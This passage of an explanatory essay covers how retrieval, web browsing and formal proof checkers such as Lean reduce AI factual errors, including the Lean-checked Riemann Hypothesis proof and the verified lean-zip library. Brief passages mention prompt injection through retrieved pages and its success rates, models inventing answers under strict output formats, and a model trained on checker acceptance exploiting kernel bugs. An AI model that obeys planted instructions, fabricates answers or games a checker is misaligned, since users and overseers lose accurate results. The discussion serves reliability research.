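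| The same lookup model with its database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The lookup model nearly matches one 18 times its size. On a test of rare facts it scores 50.8%, compared with 29.2% for Llama 2. The comparison with Llama favors the small model because it trained only on Wikipedia, but the ordinary model in the top row trained on the same text and scored only 22.7%. This result also supports the idea that rarity matters more than capacity. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that a model may not reliably learn a fact unless it appears hundreds of times in the training data, whereas a database needs only one entry.

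About 68% of the claims in the lookup model's biographies still had no support. Some database entries are wrong because a language model extracted them. The database also covers only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, so the model supplies everything else in a biography itself.

Matching causes errors too. The software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the entries, and accepts the closest one if the similarity is at least 0.6. A query about someone who isn't in the database can therefore return the record of a person with a similar name, when it should return nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce such errors but leave more queries without a result. The model still completed 38.5% of short facts with its database switched off, so it clearly retains, or can guess, a good deal.

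### From the collection to the answer

Most retrieval systems search ordinary documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software divides the documents into passages, finds those that best match the question, and puts the top few into the model's input. The answer has to be in the collection, the search has to find it, and the model has to use it correctly:

success = P(in the collection) × P(found, if there) × P(used correctly, if found)

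With probabilities of 98%, 95% and 97%, this gives

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

The system fails on about one question in ten, even though each step looks reliable. Of every 1,000 questions, 20 fail because the collection doesn't contain the answer, 49 because the search misses it, and 28 because the model misuses it. A model that always read perfectly would prevent only the last 28 failures. To reduce the total failure rate to 1%, each of the three steps would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

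The search step seems to decide the result in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues. They gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model the four best-matching Wikipedia articles for each question and compared it with a lookup model of the same size. The model with articles scored higher on short facts (75.8% to 58.7%) but lower on rare facts (37.5% to 52.0%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did better on short facts because those questions came word for word from Wikipedia, which made the right article very easy to find.

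### When the text is not enough

In the example above, the model lacks the text it needs for 69 of every 1,000 questions and should abstain on them. *Sufficient Context* (2024) compares models' answers with and without enough retrieved text to answer the question. Without enough text, all the models gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have abstained, and the smallest, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, had particular trouble. Even with enough text, a model that didn't answer correctly was usually more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain.

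The models also answered a large share of questions correctly without enough text, presumably from memory, so a rule against guessing would lose some right answers. If the model guessed on all 69 questions and got 40% right, right answers would rise from 903 to about 931 per 1,000, and wrong ones from 28 to about 69. The extra right answers might be worth the extra errors for trivia, but clearly not for drug doses.

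These were models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a more recent test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Developers can evidently make models much better at reporting that they couldn't look something up.

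The required answer format can discourage a model from abstaining. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of GPT-5.2 in which researchers removed the images that questions referred to. The model seemed more willing than its predecessors to make up an answer, partly because some prompts had strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which it followed. The same could happen with a schema that requires a number and has no way to record that the system found none. Adding a "not found" option takes little work and would at least make abstention possible.

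Software can't easily force a model to abstain when a document search doesn't find the answer. A database query fails when no entry matches, but a search over millions of passages almost always returns something, and deciding whether it answers the question requires reading it.

### Browsing on and off

OpenAI has tested gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of its 2025 model GPT-5, with and without web access. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* cover the same three tests of long factual answers. A hallucination here is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

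| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.6 times |
| Particular objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.8 times |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7 times |

Browsing helped on every test, and most on biographies, but did not provide even one nine.

Browsing also brought the error rates of different models closer together. On biographies, they ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models without browsing, and from 1.0% to 5.7% across the five that OpenAI tested with it. The highest error rate with browsing was almost six times the lowest, so the choice of model still mattered.

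Ordinary questions are harder than these tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts from real use, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong even with browsing, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, an earlier reasoning model with the same web access, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Biographies are probably easier because one well-known page often has most of the answer, while real users also ask questions that no single page covers.

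### Two kinds of bad citation

Retrieval lets a system cite its sources, which users can check. A citation can be wrong because the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

A lookup can settle whether a source exists. If an answer cites a court case, software can compare the names, court, year and page number with the official records. All of them must match, because an invented citation may give the volume and page of a different, real case. Software can also check a quotation by searching the document for the exact words, and it can run these checks on every citation. The lookup may reject a real case that is missing from the records, but it will not accept an invented one unless the records are wrong.

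Checking whether the case supports the claim requires reading the case. The passage may come from the losing side's argument or a dissenting judge, or the ruling may apply only in another state. Another language model can read the case and may catch many of these errors, but it is not an external check and can misread the passage in the same way as the first model.

Suppose 4% of a system's citations are invented and 6% are real but do not support the claim. Checking that every source exists would catch the 4% but miss the 6%. The missed ones are harder for users to spot than invented ones, because each leads to a real document.

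### Legal research tools

Law is a good test of retrieval because commercial publishers already have large, carefully maintained collections. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested three AI research tools from such publishers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieved legal documents before answering.

A third of Westlaw's answers contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI had a significantly lower rate than Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, even among answers that addressed the question. Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers 18% of the time, Westlaw 25% and Ask Practical Law AI 62%. Many of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers may reflect a gap in its collection, since the other two tools search a wider body of case law and primary sources.

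Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more claims that can be wrong. This could account for much of the difference. A tool that hallucinates in 17% of its 219-word answers would hallucinate in about 26% of 350-word answers at the same rate per word.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) still relies on the Stanford results, which it summarises as hallucinations in over 17% of cases. Its researchers treat such errors as inherent and focus on flagging omissions and unsupported claims for a person to check. This is a sensible precaution, but the figure describes products from 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since.

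The GPT-5.2 card from December 2025 reports a much lower hallucination rate. With browsing on, it was below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. This is presumably a share of individual claims, while the Stanford figures are shares of whole answers. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 8% of answers with eight claims will contain an error, and about 26% of answers with thirty. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from counting claims instead of answers. The questions also came from ChatGPT users rather than from a test designed for legal research, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

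OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the same effect. In conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But the share of answers with an error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. That share matters more when a single error is serious, such as a false citation in a legal filing.

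In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was significantly more accurate than GPT-5.3 Instant on a set of deliberately difficult medical, legal and financial prompts (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). Accuracy on legal questions is very likely improving, but these results don't show how often a current legal tool cites a real case for a claim it doesn't support.

### False and outdated sources

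A system can find a document, read it correctly and still give a wrong answer because the document is wrong. A larger model would give the same wrong answer from that document, just as it would from a faulty calculator. The theorem by Houliston and colleagues assumes a correct database, so it doesn't cover this case.

Tests of factual accuracy may miss some of these errors. OpenAI graded the answers in the GPT-5.2 card with a language model that could search the web. A false page that misled GPT-5.2 could also mislead the grader into marking its wrong answer correct.

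Retrieval handles outdated facts better than memory does. A model's memorised facts stay fixed after training, while someone can correct a database entry in seconds. Zhao and colleagues tested a related operation, deletion, on the entries for a group of fictional authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about them, and its other abilities did not suffer. By the same logic, when a hospital updates a child's weight, every model that reads the record gets the new figure at the next query.

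Because the web has no single record to correct, an old dosing guideline can stay online beside its replacement, and a search that ranks pages by how well they match the question may return either. Retrieval could therefore supply the same outdated fentanyl conversion factor that Krohn-Grimberghe found in a calculator. Similarly, a legal search may return an overturned ruling whose text does not show that it was overturned. Magesh and colleagues found slightly higher hallucination rates on questions that depended on place or date, though rates were also high on general questions. Storing a date with each document and filtering by it before the model reads anything would prevent some of these mistakes.

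Retrieval also exposes the model to text written by outsiders. Some pages contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model, an attack known as prompt injection. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, which OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card, attackers who had 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were meant to make the model do something harmful, such as steal data. Resisting hidden instructions does not protect a model from a page that simply gives wrong information, such as an incorrect dose.

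## Proof checkers for mathematics

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, apart from a few agreed starting assumptions. Judging it means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. By contrast, a model can't find a wrong dose on a web page by reading more carefully, because the page can look exactly like one that gives the right dose. A computer can check a proof if the author writes it in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and it soon spread to mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

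### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a small example in his talks. It begins with a definition:

`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

A whole number n is odd, in other words, if some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. The theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd:

`theorem square_of_odd_is_odd : odd n → odd (n * n)`

These two lines are the specification, the precise statement that a proof has to establish. From there, the procedure is as follows.

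1. The author writes a proof under the statement, usually as a script of short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "use this value for k".
2. A large program called the elaborator carries out the commands and builds a proof term. This is a low-level object that spells out every rule and earlier theorem the proof uses, and what it applies each one to.
3. The kernel, a small separate program, works through the proof term. Where the term applies a theorem of the form "if A, then B", the kernel confirms that the author has supplied a proof of exactly A before it accepts B.
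4. The kernel compares what the whole term proves with the statement at the top. If they match, it accepts the theorem.

To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number n is odd, the author starts with a k for which n = 2k + 1 and must supply an m for which n × n = 2m + 1. Since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1, m is 2k² + 2k. When k is 1, for example, n is 3, m is 4, and 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. If the author supplies 2k² + k by mistake, m is 3 and 2 × 3 + 1 is 7 instead of 9. The required equation is then false, so it has no valid proof term and Lean rejects the proof.

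The kernel's verdict does not depend on the author's skill or honesty, or on the quality of the elaborator, since the worst a faulty elaborator can do is build a term that the kernel rejects. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A language model is another untrusted source of terms. De Moura gives the example of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who used a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote to resolve an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize. (Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand open problems, and AI developers now often use them as tests.) Nobody had to decide how far to trust ChatGPT, because the kernel checked the proof.

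### Axioms and missing steps

Every proof relies on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if they imply each other, another lets the person writing a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection. Most mathematicians use all three without questioning them.

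An author can also add new axioms, and could even add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept this because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for an unwritten proof, and code containing it compiles with only a warning. A reader therefore needs to see the axioms too. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and a placeholder anywhere in the chain appears in the list.

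Amateur claims often fail at this level. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* contains an earlier claim to have formalized the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. When questioned, its author conceded having treated the first version "more like a sketch than a finished formalization". The author then posted a new version, supposedly free of axioms and placeholders, and described its main result as a biconditional, a statement that the hypothesis holds exactly when something else does. Such a statement can be true without settling whether the hypothesis itself is true.

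### Retrying until a proof passes

Because a proof checker only rejects, the model has to keep trying until a proof passes. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting a proof is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a sound checker, none of the failed attempts gets through, however many there are. Setting the formula equal to a target s and solving for k gives k = ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − p), which leads to these numbers of attempts:

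| Chance that one attempt succeeds | For a 90% chance of a proof | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Each extra nine of reliability takes about 2.3/p more attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Under the power law for scaling, each nine instead multiplies the required resources by the same factor, which is far worse. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore be quite useful with a sound checker, if attempts take little compute and don't all fail in the same way.

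Soundness matters more as the problem gets harder. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a bad proof one time in a thousand. Among the proofs it accepts, the share that are bad is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

where f is the chance of accepting a bad one. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, about 0.9% of accepted proofs are bad. If it succeeds on 0.1%, half of them are. Using a second language model as the judge runs into this problem, since such a judge may look reliable on homework and still mislead on open problems, where nearly every attempt is wrong.

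### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. This is the largest test so far of the idea that nobody has to trust a proof's author.

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Riemann hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

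Alpöge says the work started in earnest on 6 October and the decisive step came on 15 November. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge said he did not yet understand the parts Claude had contributed, and warned that his description of them "might make zero sense".

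Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no proof in ordinary mathematical language. News reports said that a written version would run to 250,000 pages, a figure that came from him. He later said it was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 24 years.

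No person had read the proof. Its author said he did not fully understand it, and his employer had gone public the day before. A referee would have had good reason to be suspicious, but the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later.

Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, applies four criteria from a Xena Project blog post dated 12 November. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's release, so anyone outside his circle is unlikely to have tailored the criteria to this proof. The criteria require that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

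The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on the project that put it there. It states that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary value and the statement excludes that point. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, and Alpöge could not have changed it to suit his proof.

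Compiling was slow but comparatively straightforward. Dozens of people did it and got the same exported proof file. The export contains the proof terms but none of the original code. This omission matters because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could in principle tamper with the process. A checker that reads only the export never runs that code.

The third criterion guards against a subtler trick, in which an author could redefine a symbol somewhere in 17 million lines so that a theorem appears to state the Riemann Hypothesis but means something easier to prove. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Comparator was already a standard tool, and Anthropic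 had used it in August 2026 on the Lean version of a smaller result about the zeta function.

The most detailed evidence for the fourth criterion comes from Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who kept a public log of his checks. The results below come from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

| Check | Result by 22 November |
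|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Lean's official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted every file |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, on the full export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted in a little over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, one file at a time | Accepted every file |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard ones |
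| Rebuilding the project on a machine with no network | The same export, byte for byte (61.5 billion bytes) |

Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised it. His log shows the official kernel's single run through the full export still in progress on 22 November, although the joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the checkers that had examined the export. Another volunteer may have finished the run first. The discrepancy matters little because several other checkers gave the same result.

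Sutherland also tried to derive from the proof another statement that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible test of the specification, because if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were subtly wrong, the equivalent statement would probably not follow.

The five theorems include a generalized version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Neither it nor Sutherland's checks cover the even wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar hypothesis to hold.

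On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a paper by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis, without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, soon identified possible problems in the argument. Masullo may be able to repair them. As in ordinary refereeing, readers have to settle that by working through the paper, which usually takes months, whereas nobody had to work through the 17 million lines.

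### Knowing that it is true

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called Alpöge's proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human yet understands it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University similarly said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer checks far more strictly than he does, but he still has to do the work of understanding. Mathematicians read proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, which a kernel's pass-or-fail result doesn't provide. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could cut the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and possibly under 1,000.

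A correct solution qualifies for the Clay Institute's prize only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have accepted it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, since its rules date from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. At about the same time, the institute moved the hypothesis from its "unsolved" problems to its "active" ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, though that report's headline wrongly says the institute has recognised the solution. No journal had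 published a readable version of the proof by December, so under the usual rules an award could not come before the end of 2028.

These are weak objections to using proof checkers to reduce error. A hospital checking a formula needs a correct verdict, even if the proof offers no insight.

### OpenAI's results

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI wrote out the result in Lean as well as in a 166-page paper. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates how long the formalization would have taken people. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours. The comparison favours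 the machines because it sets one person's working hours against elapsed time on an unstated number of computers, and the factor of 20 is a guess. Even so, formalization clearly takes far less labour than it did, and that labour was long the main reason mathematicians didn't bother with it.

The time needed to formalize known theorems has also fallen sharply. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to do. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled and checked the code himself, and he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

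Despite its Lean proof, the Navier–Stokes result does not yet command as much confidence as the Riemann one, as UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* notes. One likely reason is that outsiders have done less to check its statement and axioms, and a Lean proof is only as convincing as those checks. For the Riemann Hypothesis, a vetted statement was ready and dozens of volunteers ran their own checks.

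In October, OpenAI released a further 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Coverage, in the error formula, was well below 100%. A reader of a manuscript with a Lean proof can check the statement and the axioms and leave the rest to the kernel. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to referee every line, and a single release of this size could occupy specialists for years. If 5% of a model's informal proofs are wrong, a hundred of them contain about five bad ones, and readers can't tell which without refereeing them all.

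### Theorems that say the wrong thing

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant, because that is a question about ordinary language.

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors apart from the number itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd one exists. If someone formalizes the definition but forgets "apart from the number itself", no number above 1 is perfect, because the divisors of any n above 1 include both 1 and n and so add up to more than n. The statement "no odd number above 1 is perfect" then has a proof of a few lines. A kernel would correctly accept that proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

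Lean's conventions can also make a statement mean something its writer didn't intend. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that two natural numbers are equal has stated only that a is no larger than b.

Such mistakes are common even in widely used material. In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems written in both ordinary and formal language, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half, though some were harmless simplifications. They then tested how often an AI system could read a problem in ordinary language, formalize it, and prove a statement that matched the original. The best published results for the separate steps were 97% for formalizing and 69% for proving, which together would imply a success rate of about 67%.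 The full process succeeded less than 40% of the time, and reached 70% only after they corrected the problem set. School-level problems are also easier to formalize than research mathematics, where a single sentence may draw on dozens of definitions.

Sometimes the error is in the original problem statement. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle found and formalized a proof of Erdős problem 124 within hours. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle had proved this weaker version, and the problem Erdős presumably had in mind remained open.

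Automated search makes the problem of misstated theorems worse, because it finds the easy problems first and a misstated problem is often easy. Suppose a system attempts 100 open problems, 5 of which have a mistake in the formal statement that makes them easy. If it proves 80% of those 5 and 2% of the 95 correctly stated problems, it produces 4 proofs of the wrong statement and about 2 of the right one. The proof checker's kernel would accept all six, so about two thirds of the announced solutions would be wrong even though only 5% of the formal statements were.

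There are decent defences against faulty formal statements. A person can read a statement even when nobody can read the proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, that meant reading a few lines and the Mathlib definitions behind them, rather than 17 million lines of proof. Researchers can also test definitions on known cases. An attempt to prove in Lean that 6 is perfect would fail under the faulty definition above, immediately revealing the error. The best defence is to use a statement that other people wrote and vetted before anyone had a proof to defend. These methods work well for famous problems, which have many interested readers, but there may be nobody interested in checking an obscure lemma in one of 722 manuscripts.

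### Faults in the kernel

Proof checkers, like other software, have bugs. A single bug in the kernel can make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, a bug that lets someone prove 0 = 1 also lets them prove both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

In July 2026, a fault in the checking led two checkers to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to 10^20 and somewhat beyond. De Moura published a postmortem of the false disproof. In March of that year, an AI model had helped to find several bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

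The Collatz result drew wide attention because it was sensational, but a false proof of a dull lemma would attract far less. A model could also exploit a bug in the kernel without anyone intending it to. If developers train a model by rewarding proofs that the kernel accepts, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one, and a model that makes millions of attempts has many chances to find such a proof by accident.

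The first defence is to have several kernels. De Moura points to a public site where anyone can submit one, and argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If two kernels each miss one flawed proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both miss only one in a million. But two checkers accepted the same false result in the Collatz case, so kernels' faults can't be assumed to be unrelated. People who write a new kernel may learn the rules from an existing one and copy its mistakes. Still, agreement among several kernels written by different people in different languages is strong evidence, and Alpöge's proof had that agreement.

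Kernel bugs are also quick to fix, because a kernel is small and an accepted falsehood points to the fault. Developers can then rerun the corrected checker on old proofs. Any proof that depended on the bug would fail, and the others would still pass. Sutherland's run times suggest that this is practical even for the largest proof in existence, which con-leche checked in about three minutes. Human refereeing has no such remedy, since nobody rereads forty years of journals after learning that a referee was careless.

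A more ambitious approach is to prove that the checker is sound. According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron, two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof. That would rule out faults in the checker's rules like the Collatz one, as well as any contradiction in Lean's logic that a proof could exploit.

The guarantee is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. If set theory did contain a contradiction, the damage would extend far beyond any single theorem, even the Riemann Hypothesis. Some checker also had to accept the proof of soundness, but that proof is fixed, so people can recheck it with as many kernels as they like. A faulty compiler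 or processor could still make a sound checker print the wrong verdict, so compilers and processors are part of the trusted base too. For a mathematical proof, the simplest precaution is to run different checkers on different machines.

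## Proofs about software and hardware

A mathematical theorem is settled once its proof passes, but a program still has to run. Someone has to write a specification of what the program must do, and a proof then shows that the code meets it for every input. The proof checker checks only that match between code and specification. A proved program can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, or if there is a fault in the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, the runtime that manages its memory and files, or the machine that executes it.

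### What each kind of check guarantees

Suppose a function should compute a dose of 15 mg per kilogram, up to 1,000 mg. The programmer's code returns 1,000 for any weight above 70 kg and 15 times the weight otherwise. The cut-off should be about 66.7 kg, so a 68 kg patient gets 1,020 mg.

| Check | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Values are of the right kind, such as a number and not a name | All | Passes |
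| Finite tests | The output is right | Only those tested | Passes at 20 kg and 80 kg, fails at 68 kg |
| Static analysis | Certain common faults, such as division by zero, can't happen | All, if the analyser is sound | Passes |
| Full proof | Whatever the specification states | All that the specification covers | No proof exists |

The order is rough, because a test can check a much richer property than a static analyser can, though for far fewer inputs. Many commercial analysers also aren't sound, since they ignore some possible faults to avoid giving programmers too many false alarms.

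Testing can still give considerable confidence. If a program fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, so three million passing tests are decent evidence that the program fails less than once in a million uses. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a low failure rate does not stop an attacker who is looking for the one bad input.

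### How a proof covers every input

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues give a small example in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), a function that reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. The function keeps two numbers, the digits still to process and the result so far. Each pass through a loop moves the last digit of the first number to the end of the second. For 123, the pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321).

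The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, it is that finishing the reversal from the remaining digits and the result so far gives the correct answer for the original number. This is true at the start, when no digits have moved, and each pass keeps it true, so the result is correct when no digits remain. The argument covers all roughly four billion possible inputs without running the code on any of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes.

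With Dafny, a programming language built for verification, or Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer adds invariants to the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This is often easier than writing a Lean proof, but the solver is a large program that becomes part of the trusted base. De Moura, who is not a neutral source because he created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that proofs of this kind often break when the solver changes.

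### The lean-zip experiment

Zlib is a C library that compresses data for web traffic, file systems and many other uses. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the nonprofit that develops Lean had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with very little guidance. According to de Moura's essay, the work had four steps.

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method inside it.
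2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude stated and proved its key properties as theorems.
4. It began a faster version, to be followed by a proof that the two are equivalent.

The result, called lean-zip, took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). Its main theorem is that, for any data smaller than 2^30 bytes (about 1 GB) and any compression level,

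decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Claude used a step counter in its proof, and the size limit keeps the counter from running out. The limit has nothing to do with compression, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. Still, a user who hears only that decompression returns the original data will not know that the guarantee stops at 1 GB.

Some useless programs also satisfy the theorem. If compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, then decompress(compress(data)) = data for every input, but the data is not compressed. Two functions that share a private format no other software can read would also satisfy it.

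Adding the requirement that the output be shorter than the input would not work, because no lossless compressor can meet it for every file. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to share one compressed form, and the decompressor could not recover both.

A better addition is a specification of the format, which requires the decompressor to read any valid file and the compressor to write valid files. lean-zip's proofs go beyond the round trip and cover DEFLATE, its Huffman codes, and a checksum. The zlib test suite also gives some protection, since a decompressor that only copied its input would fail on the first properly compressed file. But DEFLATE lets a compressor store data uncompressed behind a short header, so a program could follow the full standard without making any file smaller. How well lean-zip compresses therefore has to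 be measured.

Writing down the format is error-prone. Senjak (2018), who built an earlier verified version of DEFLATE in Coq, found the published standard hard to read and easy to misunderstand. He wrote a precise mathematical specification and tested it on a standard collection of files, because there was nothing more authoritative to prove it against.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author used a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not cause the agent to give up.

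Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. In the verified code, they found no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer (a reserved block of memory). They found two bugs elsewhere.

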